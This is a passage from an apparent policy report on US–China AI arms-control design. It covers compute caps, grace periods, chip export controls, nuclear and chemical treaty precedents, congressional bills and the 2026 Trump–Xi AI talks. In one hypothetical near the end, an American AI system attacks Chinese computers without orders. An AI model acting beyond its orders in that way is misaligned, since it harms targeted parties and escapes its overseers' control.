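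Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and fitted the model to it, so it is not an independent prediction. The model is more useful for showing the effect of compute. A follower still six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in only 4.4 months.

Supporters of a grace period could reply that the chip controls would provide protection in the meantime. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030, so China could not quickly build the largest clusters on its own. But under a common cap, this reply also removes most of the reason for the concession, because the grace period is worth something to China only if China uses more compute than the standard cap allows. The United States would have to stay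 under that cap, so with S at 180, for instance, China could use 80% more compute than the United States.

A better reply is that a cap on compute would not stop American progress. As Finke points out, developers could still improve their models with better data and methods. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader can match that pace by devoting less than 1% of its compute to making models more capable. This result depends on China learning most of what it knows from the leader. Gan inferred this from the assumed catch-up time and did not measure it. If Chinese research is stronger than Gan inferred, the leader would need to move faster. The reply also fails if a treaty halts American progress completely.

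China might also take the lead only temporarily. Gan considers a three-year pause in which the follower secretly keeps working from the start. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That outcome would not reassure a government that feared what a rival could do with a temporary lead, such as breaking into its military networks.

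Negotiators could reduce the danger by keeping the delay shorter than the expected catch-up time, though on the earlier figures for growing supply, a delay of less than a year would be worth little to China. Or, under a freeze, they could let China build up to the American level of compute and no further, which would still be a real gain for China. The United States would still lose its advantage, and the agreement would be harder to police. Gan estimates that if the follower had as much compute as the leader, deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the leader would have less time to respond.

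## Earlier treaties that promised technology while suppliers withheld it

If China asked for chips along with a grace period, an AI treaty might promise technology, as the Montreal Protocol does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain similar promises, yet the main exporters kept their own controls on sales to other treaty members. The United States and China also signed a nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but the United States did not let the trade begin until 1998.

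### The right to nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article IV offers them civilian nuclear technology. The article, as printed in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

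Article III limits this promise. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. It had promised Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG is a supplier group, meaning a group of exporting states that coordinate their export controls outside a treaty.

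The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the group's own account of its rules. Members keep a "trigger list" of items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, whose sale triggers a requirement for safeguards. A separate list covers dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could help someone build a bomb. The rules are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own laws and decides its own license applications.

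The Nuclear Suppliers Group made its rules much stricter in 1992, after Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had used uncontrolled dual-use goods in a secret weapons program. The group adopted a dual-use control list and began to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the imported item. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until these changes. Since 1994 a supplier must also be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, so a country that has joined the treaty and opened all its facilities to inspectors may still be unable to buy what it wants.

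In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, complained of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). In another statement the same day, the bloc argued that any restriction on a party with full safeguards was "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) replies that buyers and sellers trade more readily when they know the conditions in advance. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, said that the group contributes to the right to peaceful use by giving governments and industry predictability and confidence. He added that Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover dual-use equipment or technology such as reactor designs, and he presented the NSG rules as filling that gap. A critic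 could use the same fact to argue that suppliers restrict more than the treaty's parties agreed to.

The NSG says its members have refused exports to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards. This suggests the complaint is smaller in practice than in principle. But the NSG gives no figures, and refusals do not include orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal.

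The parties have not settled the dispute. In May 2026 their five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to wording about Iran, not to export controls. The suppliers' rules have lost the treaty some goodwill among developing countries but few members, and it still has 191 parties.

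### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade because India had weapons facilities that inspectors could not enter. In July 2005 the Bush administration agreed with India to seek an exemption. The NSG works by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. They approved it on September 6, 2008.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list items for civilian facilities under safeguards. It lists India's commitments in return, which were to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept IAEA safeguards at the civilian ones, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. India did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons.

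Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon, and a ban on selling it equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. India demanded an exemption without these terms. The last opponents gave way after slight changes to the text, heavy American lobbying and a statement in which India's foreign minister reaffirmed India's moratorium on nuclear testing.

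New Zealand then declared that it expected an Indian nuclear test to void the exemption. But the text provides only for consultations, and because the group decides by consensus, a single member could block a decision to stop supplying India.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes China, adopted the exemption by consensus (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Lewis (2008), an arms control specialist, wrote that Beijing had apparently tried to block it behind the scenes and dropped its opposition only after President Bush intervened with President Hu Jintao. China has since kept India from joining the group, and in February 2026 the *EurAsian Times* article *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* described China as the main obstacle.

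The exemption gave India access that some parties to the NPT lacked. In 1997 China had agreed to cancel a uranium conversion plant for Iran and had suspended the sale of two power reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015). The United States had pressed for an end to this trade. Iran was a party to the treaty, and the IAEA had not yet found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. American officials had reasons to suspect Iran, based on their own judgment and intelligence. India was not a party and had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, yet from 2008 it could buy reactors.

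In *Missed Opportunity*, Squassoni (2008) called India's exemption a serious blow to the nonproliferation regime. The exemption mainly weakened the incentive to join, since a country could now get civilian technology without giving up its weapons. Supporters could reply that India was never going to disarm, and that the deal brought more of its reactors under inspection. The Non-Aligned Movement still demands a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards.

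### Chemicals and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties. Many ingredients of these weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to apply the convention in a way that "avoids hampering" one another's economic or technological development, including trade in chemicals for permitted purposes. Its second paragraph gives them the right to research, develop and produce such chemicals. It also bars them from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention.

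The Australia Group is older than the convention. Australia brought it together in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The group's members, now more than 40, agree on lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials that each will control under its own laws. As in the NSG, the commitments are not legally binding. China is a party to the convention but not a member of the group.

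Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other developing countries have argued that these controls breach Article XI when applied to other parties to the convention. The convention has its own lists of chemicals and its own inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The critics say a country that declares its chemicals and passes its inspections should not have to satisfy a separate group that it had no part in setting up.

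The members reply that licensing is how they carry out the convention. As the OPCW notes, Article I forbids parties from helping any other state in any way to produce chemical weapons. A government that lets companies export ingredients without checking the buyer could end up providing such help.

The disagreement is over which controls are "incompatible" with the convention. Controls that only enforce Article I are compatible, but controls that block harmless trade may not be. The article contains no test for telling them apart, and no tribunal has ruled on the question. The members' position is reasonable when an ingredient is going to a suspicious buyer, but weaker when the shipment is going to a factory that OPCW inspectors visit.

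In August 1992, near the end of negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia tried to reassure developing countries on behalf of the Australia Group. It said members would review their export controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. The controls are still in place. India, once a critic, joined the group in 2018, but the issue remains unresolved for countries still outside it.

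The convention nevertheless has 193 parties, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons stockpiles that parties had declared. The convention served its main purpose despite the broken expectation of 1992, perhaps because countries joined mainly to get rid of the weapons rather than to buy chemicals.

### The US–China nuclear agreement of 1985

The 1985 agreement is the closest precedent for an AI deal between the United States and China. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, and the United States did not trust China with sensitive technology.

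US law allows major nuclear exports only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Each export still needs its own license, so an agreement does not promise any particular sale. The United States and China initialed their agreement during President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984 and signed it on July 23, 1985. China agreed to get American consent before enriching or reprocessing fuel from US-built reactors, and the United States agreed not to use its control rights to hold back China's nuclear industry out of commercial rivalry.

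The Reagan administration wanted IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on American supplies, but China refused. Under the agreement, safeguards between the two countries "are not required", and diplomats would arrange visits and exchanges of information later.

Representative Edward Markey asked why China should escape inspections that Britain, the closest US ally, had accepted. Members of Congress also worried about reports that Chinese technicians were working at a nuclear site in Pakistan. China had given its assurances about such help orally. By Markey's account, an American ambassador wrote down his understanding of them, and Chinese officials declined to sign the paper but reportedly nodded.

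In December 1985 Congress approved the agreement but added conditions. Before any export, the president had to certify that:

- the arrangements for visits and information would effectively ensure peaceful use;
- China had given more information about its nonproliferation policy, and this information did not trigger a US ban on exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons;
- a promise to consider some Chinese requests "favorably" would not prejudice American decisions.

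The agreement took effect on December 30, 1985, but neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added more conditions, including a "clear and unequivocal" assurance that China was not helping any other country get nuclear weapons. President Clinton later told Congress that the United States had held back because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons program.

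In 1995, China raised the subject of implementing the agreement. From then on, Washington's first priority was to end Chinese nuclear trade with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. China had already joined the NPT in 1992. In October 1997, less than two weeks before a summit in Washington, it joined a committee of nuclear exporters that interprets the NPT's export rules. It also promised in writing not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. Clinton wrote to Congress about the required certifications on January 12, 1998 (*Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). Trade could begin once the congressional review ended on March 18.

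Exports under the 1985 US-China nuclear cooperation agreement began slowly. By April 2000 the Energy Department had held up 16 applications to export technology, because the United States wanted a blanket promise that China would not pass the technology on and China offered promises only case by case. The two governments agreed on a procedure in 2003. In 2007, 22 years after the agreement was signed, Westinghouse signed a contract to sell China four reactors, in a deal announced at $8 billion.

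The delay cost American companies sales and did not stop China's nuclear power program, because China bought its first large foreign reactors from France in the meantime. But the delay gave Washington a bargaining tool that it kept after 1998. Einhorn (1998), in *Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China*, told Congress that if China broke its assurances, the United States could withhold new licenses and revoke existing ones.

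The timing of China's steps in 1997 suggests that the prospect of American reactors influenced its policy on Iran. That prospect had less effect on its policy on Pakistan, where China later built reactors that the US government considered inconsistent with Nuclear Suppliers Group rules.

A ten-year grace period starting when the two governments signed the agreement would have expired in July 1995, before the United States had allowed any exports under it. If an AI treaty tied a grace period for China to a promise of chips, and Washington attached similar conditions to those chips, China could use up the grace period waiting for them.

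### The chip controls at the World Trade Organization

China has also challenged the chip controls under existing trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning or restricting exports, and require them to treat every member as well as the most favored one. In October 2022 China accused the United States of flouting the equal-treatment rule, according to Kanth (2022) in *WTO*. On December 12 it requested formal consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, in the case known as DS615.

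China's commerce ministry called the complaint a necessary way to defend the country's legitimate interests, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. According to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*, a spokesperson for the US trade representative replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them.

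The United States kept this position while taking part in the consultations. It let Taiwan join them after Taiwan pointed out that its companies earned 26% of the world's chip revenue in 2021. It refused to let Russia join because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

The WTO listed the case as "in consultations" at the end of 2022. China has not won a ruling, and BIS has tightened the controls since then.

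The American defense rests on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment "directly or indirectly" and war "or other emergency in international relations".

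The United States argues that the words "which it considers" leave the decision to each member, so a WTO panel cannot review it. A panel rejected this reading in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels can check whether the listed circumstances exist. It found that they did exist in Russia's case. On December 9, 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, other panels found that American steel and aluminum tariffs did not meet the test.

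The United States would have a better case on chips than on steel, because AI chips have military uses. China could answer that most of the buyers are ordinary companies. It could also point to the H200 sales, which the United States approved in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. Those sales make it harder for the United States to argue that its essential security requires keeping the chip out of China.

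Even if China won, the ruling might have no effect. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States has blocked new appointments, so the ruling could not take effect while the appeal was pending. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists American reasons for the block, including the body's missed deadlines and its treatment of earlier decisions as binding precedent. The National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out in December 2022 that the United States could use such an appeal to negate a ruling on chips. If a ruling did take effect, it could allow China to retaliate, for example with tariffs, but it could not force Nvidia to ship chips to China.

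If an AI treaty promised technology but did not mention national security, the United States would probably claim a similar exception. Negotiators could try to prevent this by stating in the treaty which controls it overrides, but the United States might not sign it then.

### What carries over to AI chips

General promises of access to technology have not overridden national export licensing. A promise of "the fullest possible exchange" lets each exporter decide what is possible. A promise of chips would be harder to evade if it specified the type, quantity and delivery date, just as the ozone treaty's schedules specify which harmful chemicals must be cut, by how much and by when.

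The nuclear and chemical treaties survived disputes over access to technology, but an AI treaty might not. Each of those treaties has nearly 200 parties, most of which would lose security if it collapsed. If an AI treaty depended mainly on the United States and China, it could end as soon as China decided that the United States had broken its promise.

India's exemption suggests that a major supplier can open trade with one country if it is determined enough. Washington could relax its own AI chip controls without the consent of 45 governments. But China has no vote in BIS, as it has in the NSG.

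The most important difference is verification. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention combined promised access with inspections, so inspectors were already at work while governments argued about particular sales. The 1985 agreement left verification details for later, and Congress would not allow exports until the president had certified them.

| Arrangement | What can be checked | Who checks |
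|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear material and facilities | IAEA inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared chemicals, factories and stockpiles | OPCW inspectors |
| US–China nuclear agreement | American-supplied reactors, parts and material | Visiting US officials |
| H200 sales to China since 2026 | Chip performance and certain remote users | American laboratories, buyers and exporters |

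AI has no international inspectorate, and chips are harder to monitor after a sale than uranium. An inspector can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a banned model or recommended videos. The checks on H200 sales do not establish what a chip computes.

An AI treaty could begin with inspections of large data centers, then release chips in fixed amounts after each clean report. This would give China a clearer path than the open-ended conditions of 1985, but it would not fully answer the American objection. Nuclear inspectors look for material diverted from civilian to military use, whereas a powerful AI model trained openly for business could be useful to an army without being diverted.

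A long wait would also hurt China more with chips than it did with reactors. A reactor that arrives years late can still produce electricity for decades. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS assumed that each generation of AI computing lasts 12 months. At that pace, a delay as long as the one between 1985 and 1998 would span 12 generations.

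## Whether Washington could grant and keep a concession to China

The 1985 nuclear agreement with China stalled because Congress set conditions for carrying it out after the president signed it. An AI agreement could face the same division of power. A president can allow more chip sales to China without Congress's approval, but the same president or the next one can stop them just as easily. A grace period would be part of an international agreement, and if that agreement were a treaty, 34 of the 100 senators could block it.

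### The president's power over export licenses

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress has handed much of its control over exports to the president. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, including the current one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. After an earlier law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2018 act restored their power to control these exports without an emergency declaration.

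Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the president "shall control" exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of items under US jurisdiction. The president acts through the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and other agencies, according to the U.S. Code's *Administration of Export Controls* (2023). The Commerce Secretary sets up the licensing procedure. BIS sets the performance limit for chips sold to China and the presumption of denial in its own regulations, and the act prescribes neither.

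BIS can change those regulations unusually easily. Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before making it final, and companies can ask a court to overturn the result. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the usual provisions on public comment and court review. The president must notify two congressional committees of changes in advance, but the committees cannot veto them. Congress can still reject a new rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law GAO applied in its decision on the Diffusion Rule. That would take a joint resolution, and if the president vetoed it, two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override.

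A president could therefore make large concessions to China quickly. According to Khawam, the January 2026 rule allowed sales of nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. BIS could go further with another rule, for instance by raising the performance limit or extending case-by-case review to Chinese data centers abroad.

Washington could also reverse course quickly, as it did over the H20 in 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. China could hardly expect more protection from such an order than allies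 had.

Washington can also tighten controls for reasons that have little to do with China's conduct. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November rule on remote access as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A president who promised China steady access to chips for five years would have to keep that promise through similar episodes, and a successor would be free to drop it.

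### Why China is in Country Group D:5

The United States has prohibited arms sales to China since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). President George H. W. Bush suspended them after the army killed protesters in Beijing that June, and Congress wrote the suspension into law in February 1990. China is in Country Group D:5 because the group follows the State Department's embargo list, not because of anything related to AI.

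The 1990 law lets the president end the suspension by reporting to Congress either that China has made progress on political reform, including the release of political prisoners, or that ending the suspension is in the US national interest. The second ground requires no change in China. After either report, the State Department would have to take China off its list, and BIS would have to amend its own.

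Bush and Clinton repeatedly used the national-interest clause to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. In response to fears that China was gaining technology from such deals, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as defense articles and move control over them from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress has since required a policy of denial for satellite exports to China, closing the exception that presidents had used.

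Ending the whole embargo would be much harder to defend than an exception for satellites, because it would suggest that the United States was ready to sell China weapons. A president also does not need to lift the embargo to loosen the chip controls, since BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 while China stayed in D:5. Lifting it would not guarantee access to chips either. China also belongs to groups D:1 and D:4, and exports of advanced chips to those groups need a license. BIS could keep the presumption of denial by naming China separately, as it does with Macau.

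### The bills before Congress

Three bills would put chip controls into statute, where BIS could not remove them by rule. As of December 4, 2026, none was law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed was Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and he gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that this was the first time he had signaled support for the bills.

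| Bill | Main terms reported in December 2026 | Effect on an offer to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, 30 days for Congress to block other licenses, limits on remote access | The president could offer only older or weaker chips, after notice to Congress |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Little direct effect, and tracking might make sales easier to defend |
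| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for partners to align their rules | The president could not freely offer help with chip factories |

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* matters most for a concession. The U.S. Senate version (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would deny every license for a data-center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. BIS set that same limit for case-by-case review in January, and under the bill it could no longer raise it. The ban would also cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. The H200 is older, so it would be exempt. A president could therefore offer only aging chips, which would fall further behind each year.

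The April text set no end date for the ban, although BIS could revise the limits two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The 18-month ban reported in December is softer. If the bill became law on those terms in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028, about seven months before President Trump's term ends.

For chips below the ban, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, along with several certifications. One is that the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly, and never will. Khawam points out that the Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. BIS would also have to certify that the sale will not hurt the American advantage over China in total installed processing power. An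 agreement that let China build up toward the American level with American chips would deliberately reduce that advantage, so it is difficult to see how BIS could certify this.

The April text would also cancel every license already issued for such chips and block new ones until two weeks after the strategy reached Congress. It names China as a country of concern, so the bill would still cover China if it were removed from D:5.

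Congress would probably delay more sales than it blocked. The House version lets Congress stop a sale with a joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against them, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Lawmakers have had more influence by objecting informally before the formal notice arrives, but an administration can ignore those objections, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 over $8 billion in arms for Israel.

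The bills have wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 to 2 in January and a chip-tracking bill by 42 to 0 in March. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Senator Warren argued that legislation, not talks with China, should settle export policy. House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the December package took shape, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

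Passage is still uncertain. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Industry groups asked congressional leaders this September to leave the tracking bill out too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a description of AI OVERWATCH as an attack on presidential authority. Nvidia, however, seems to have softened its opposition. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now said it supported the bill.

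### A treaty or an executive agreement

A president who wanted to accept a grace period for China would have to choose among three legal forms for the agreement under US law.

| Form | Approval in the United States | Can it override an earlier US statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes, if it takes effect without further legislation |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, and in practice 60 senators to end debate | Yes, because Congress approves it by statute |
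| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Generally no |

An executive agreement made on the president's authority alone is the fastest form and the weakest. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way in 2016. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time on a president's decision. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, an executive agreement could not override it, so a promise of Blackwell chips would need a vote in Congress.

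A treaty would carry more weight but would not be permanent. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 by 88 to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute, though the country would then be breaking its international promise.

Congress would probably have to act whichever form of agreement the president chose. The grace period itself would only require the US government to tolerate China's delay. But the same agreement would put duties on American companies from the start, and a president would likely need a new law to enforce a cap on training inside the United States. Members of Congress who disliked the grace period could refuse to pass that law.

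One advantage of a grace period over a promise of chips is that Chinese negotiators would need less trust in Washington to accept it. If the United States left the agreement in the third year of a five-year grace period, China would lose the American commitments but would not have to take up its own duties any sooner. If the United States had instead promised five years of chip deliveries and stopped in the third, China would lose the remaining deliveries.

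### Byrd–Hagel: the same compliance period

On July 25, 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new emission limits for developed countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".

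The resolution was not binding, and the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 anyway. But the protocol set no targets for China and other developing countries, so it did not meet the Senate's condition, and Clinton never submitted it for approval.

Byrd–Hagel allowed countries to have different duties. Byrd told the Senate that developing countries could make commitments suited to their level of industrialization, as long as these were binding. But the text ruled out a period in which only developed countries had limits. If an AI treaty set its first limits for 2028–2032, a grace period that postponed China's limits until 2033 would fail this test. If China's limits began in 2031 instead, they would fall within the same period, and a supporter could argue that the treaty passed.

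### Kigali: a later schedule that the Senate approved

The Senate's approval of the Kigali Amendment is the best evidence that a treaty giving China extra time can pass the Senate. The amendment gave China a later schedule for cutting HFCs than it gave the United States. The Senate approved it on September 21, 2022, by 69 to 27, five votes more than the two-thirds it needed.

Kigali would also have come closer to meeting the Byrd–Hagel test than Kyoto did. China accepted binding cuts on a fixed schedule, and its first limit took effect while developed countries were still making their own cuts.

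The senators still objected to China's status. Before the final vote, they adopted, by 96 to 0, an amendment from Republicans Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah. It declared that China is not a developing country and directed the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the ozone treaty's list of developing countries. The Senate did not make American membership depend on whether that proposal succeeded. The United States joined, and China kept its later schedule and its right to aid.

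The State Department's request was on the agenda at the ozone treaty's meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. China objected to discussing it at all, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute found no progress by the following March. In Nairobi the parties also agreed on a record $965 million for the Multilateral Fund over three years, with the United States expected to pay about 20%, or roughly $193 million.

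The Kigali Amendment had several advantages in the Senate that an AI treaty may lack. Congress had already ordered cuts in HFCs in a 2020 law, so rejecting the amendment would not have spared American companies from making them. Large chemical producers held patents on the substitutes and lobbied for approval. A State Department official, John Thompson, told senators that China's slower schedule gave it no real competitive advantage, because American-made substitutes would soon replace HFCs. That argument would be hard to repeat for AI, because senators would have to weigh both the military and commercial consequences of giving China extra time.

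### Bills on China's developing-country status

After the Kigali vote, members of Congress tried to extend the Sullivan–Lee demand to other treaties. In March 2023 the House voted 415 to 0 for the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act, which would have directed the State Department to oppose developing-country status for China in international organizations. A Senate bill, the Ending China's Developing Nation Status Act, had a similar aim. Neither became law on its own, but Congress put similar provisions into the defense act for fiscal year 2024, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023. The provisions cover both the climate convention and the ozone treaty.

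These provisions direct American diplomats to seek a change in China's status, but other governments can still refuse, and China keeps any extra time it already has. The Competitive Enterprise Institute considers such requests too weak. It prefers a 2023 bill from Senator John Barrasso that would have withheld US contributions to the Multilateral Fund and the climate convention until China lost its developing-country status. Applied to an AI treaty, that approach could stop the American share of any aid but leave the grace period in place.

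The votes of 96 to 0 and 415 to 0 make it very unlikely that Congress would welcome an AI agreement that classified China as a developing country. They are weaker evidence of how Congress would treat extra time granted under another name, because every senator who voted for Kigali accepted the later schedule while also voting against the developing-country label.

### China's statement at the World Trade Organization

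China has itself given up some claims to special treatment. In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. "Special and differential treatment" is the WTO's term for the lighter rules and longer deadlines it gives developing countries. The United States had demanded such a step for years, because WTO members decide for themselves whether they count as developing.

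The statement covers only new WTO negotiations, so it doesn't affect the ozone and climate treaties. China still describes itself as a developing country, and it keeps the terms it already has. For example, when it joined the WTO in 2001, it won the right to give its farmers certain subsidies worth up to 8.5% of the value of production, compared with 5% for developed countries and 10% for most developing ones.

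An AI agreement would presumably be negotiated outside the WTO, so China could ask for a grace period without contradicting Li's statement. American negotiators could still cite it as a sign that China can take on full duties in new agreements while keeping its status in old ones. If they offered extra time, they could tie it to a measure such as installed compute per person, as the ozone treaty did with kilograms of CFCs. That would avoid calling China a developing country, but senators who remembered Byrd–Hagel would still ask when China's limits began.

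## Chip access as a bargaining term in US–China AI talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking about its risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AI.

### What the two presidents agreed

After the May summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on AI guardrails. Asked which guardrails he meant, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Next Web, *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*). The two sides signed nothing on AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

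On September 24, just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said both countries opposed AI guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Two days later the governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers without orders, for example, Washington could use the incident channel to explain before Beijing treated the attack as deliberate.

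The White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media still called it artificial intelligence in November.

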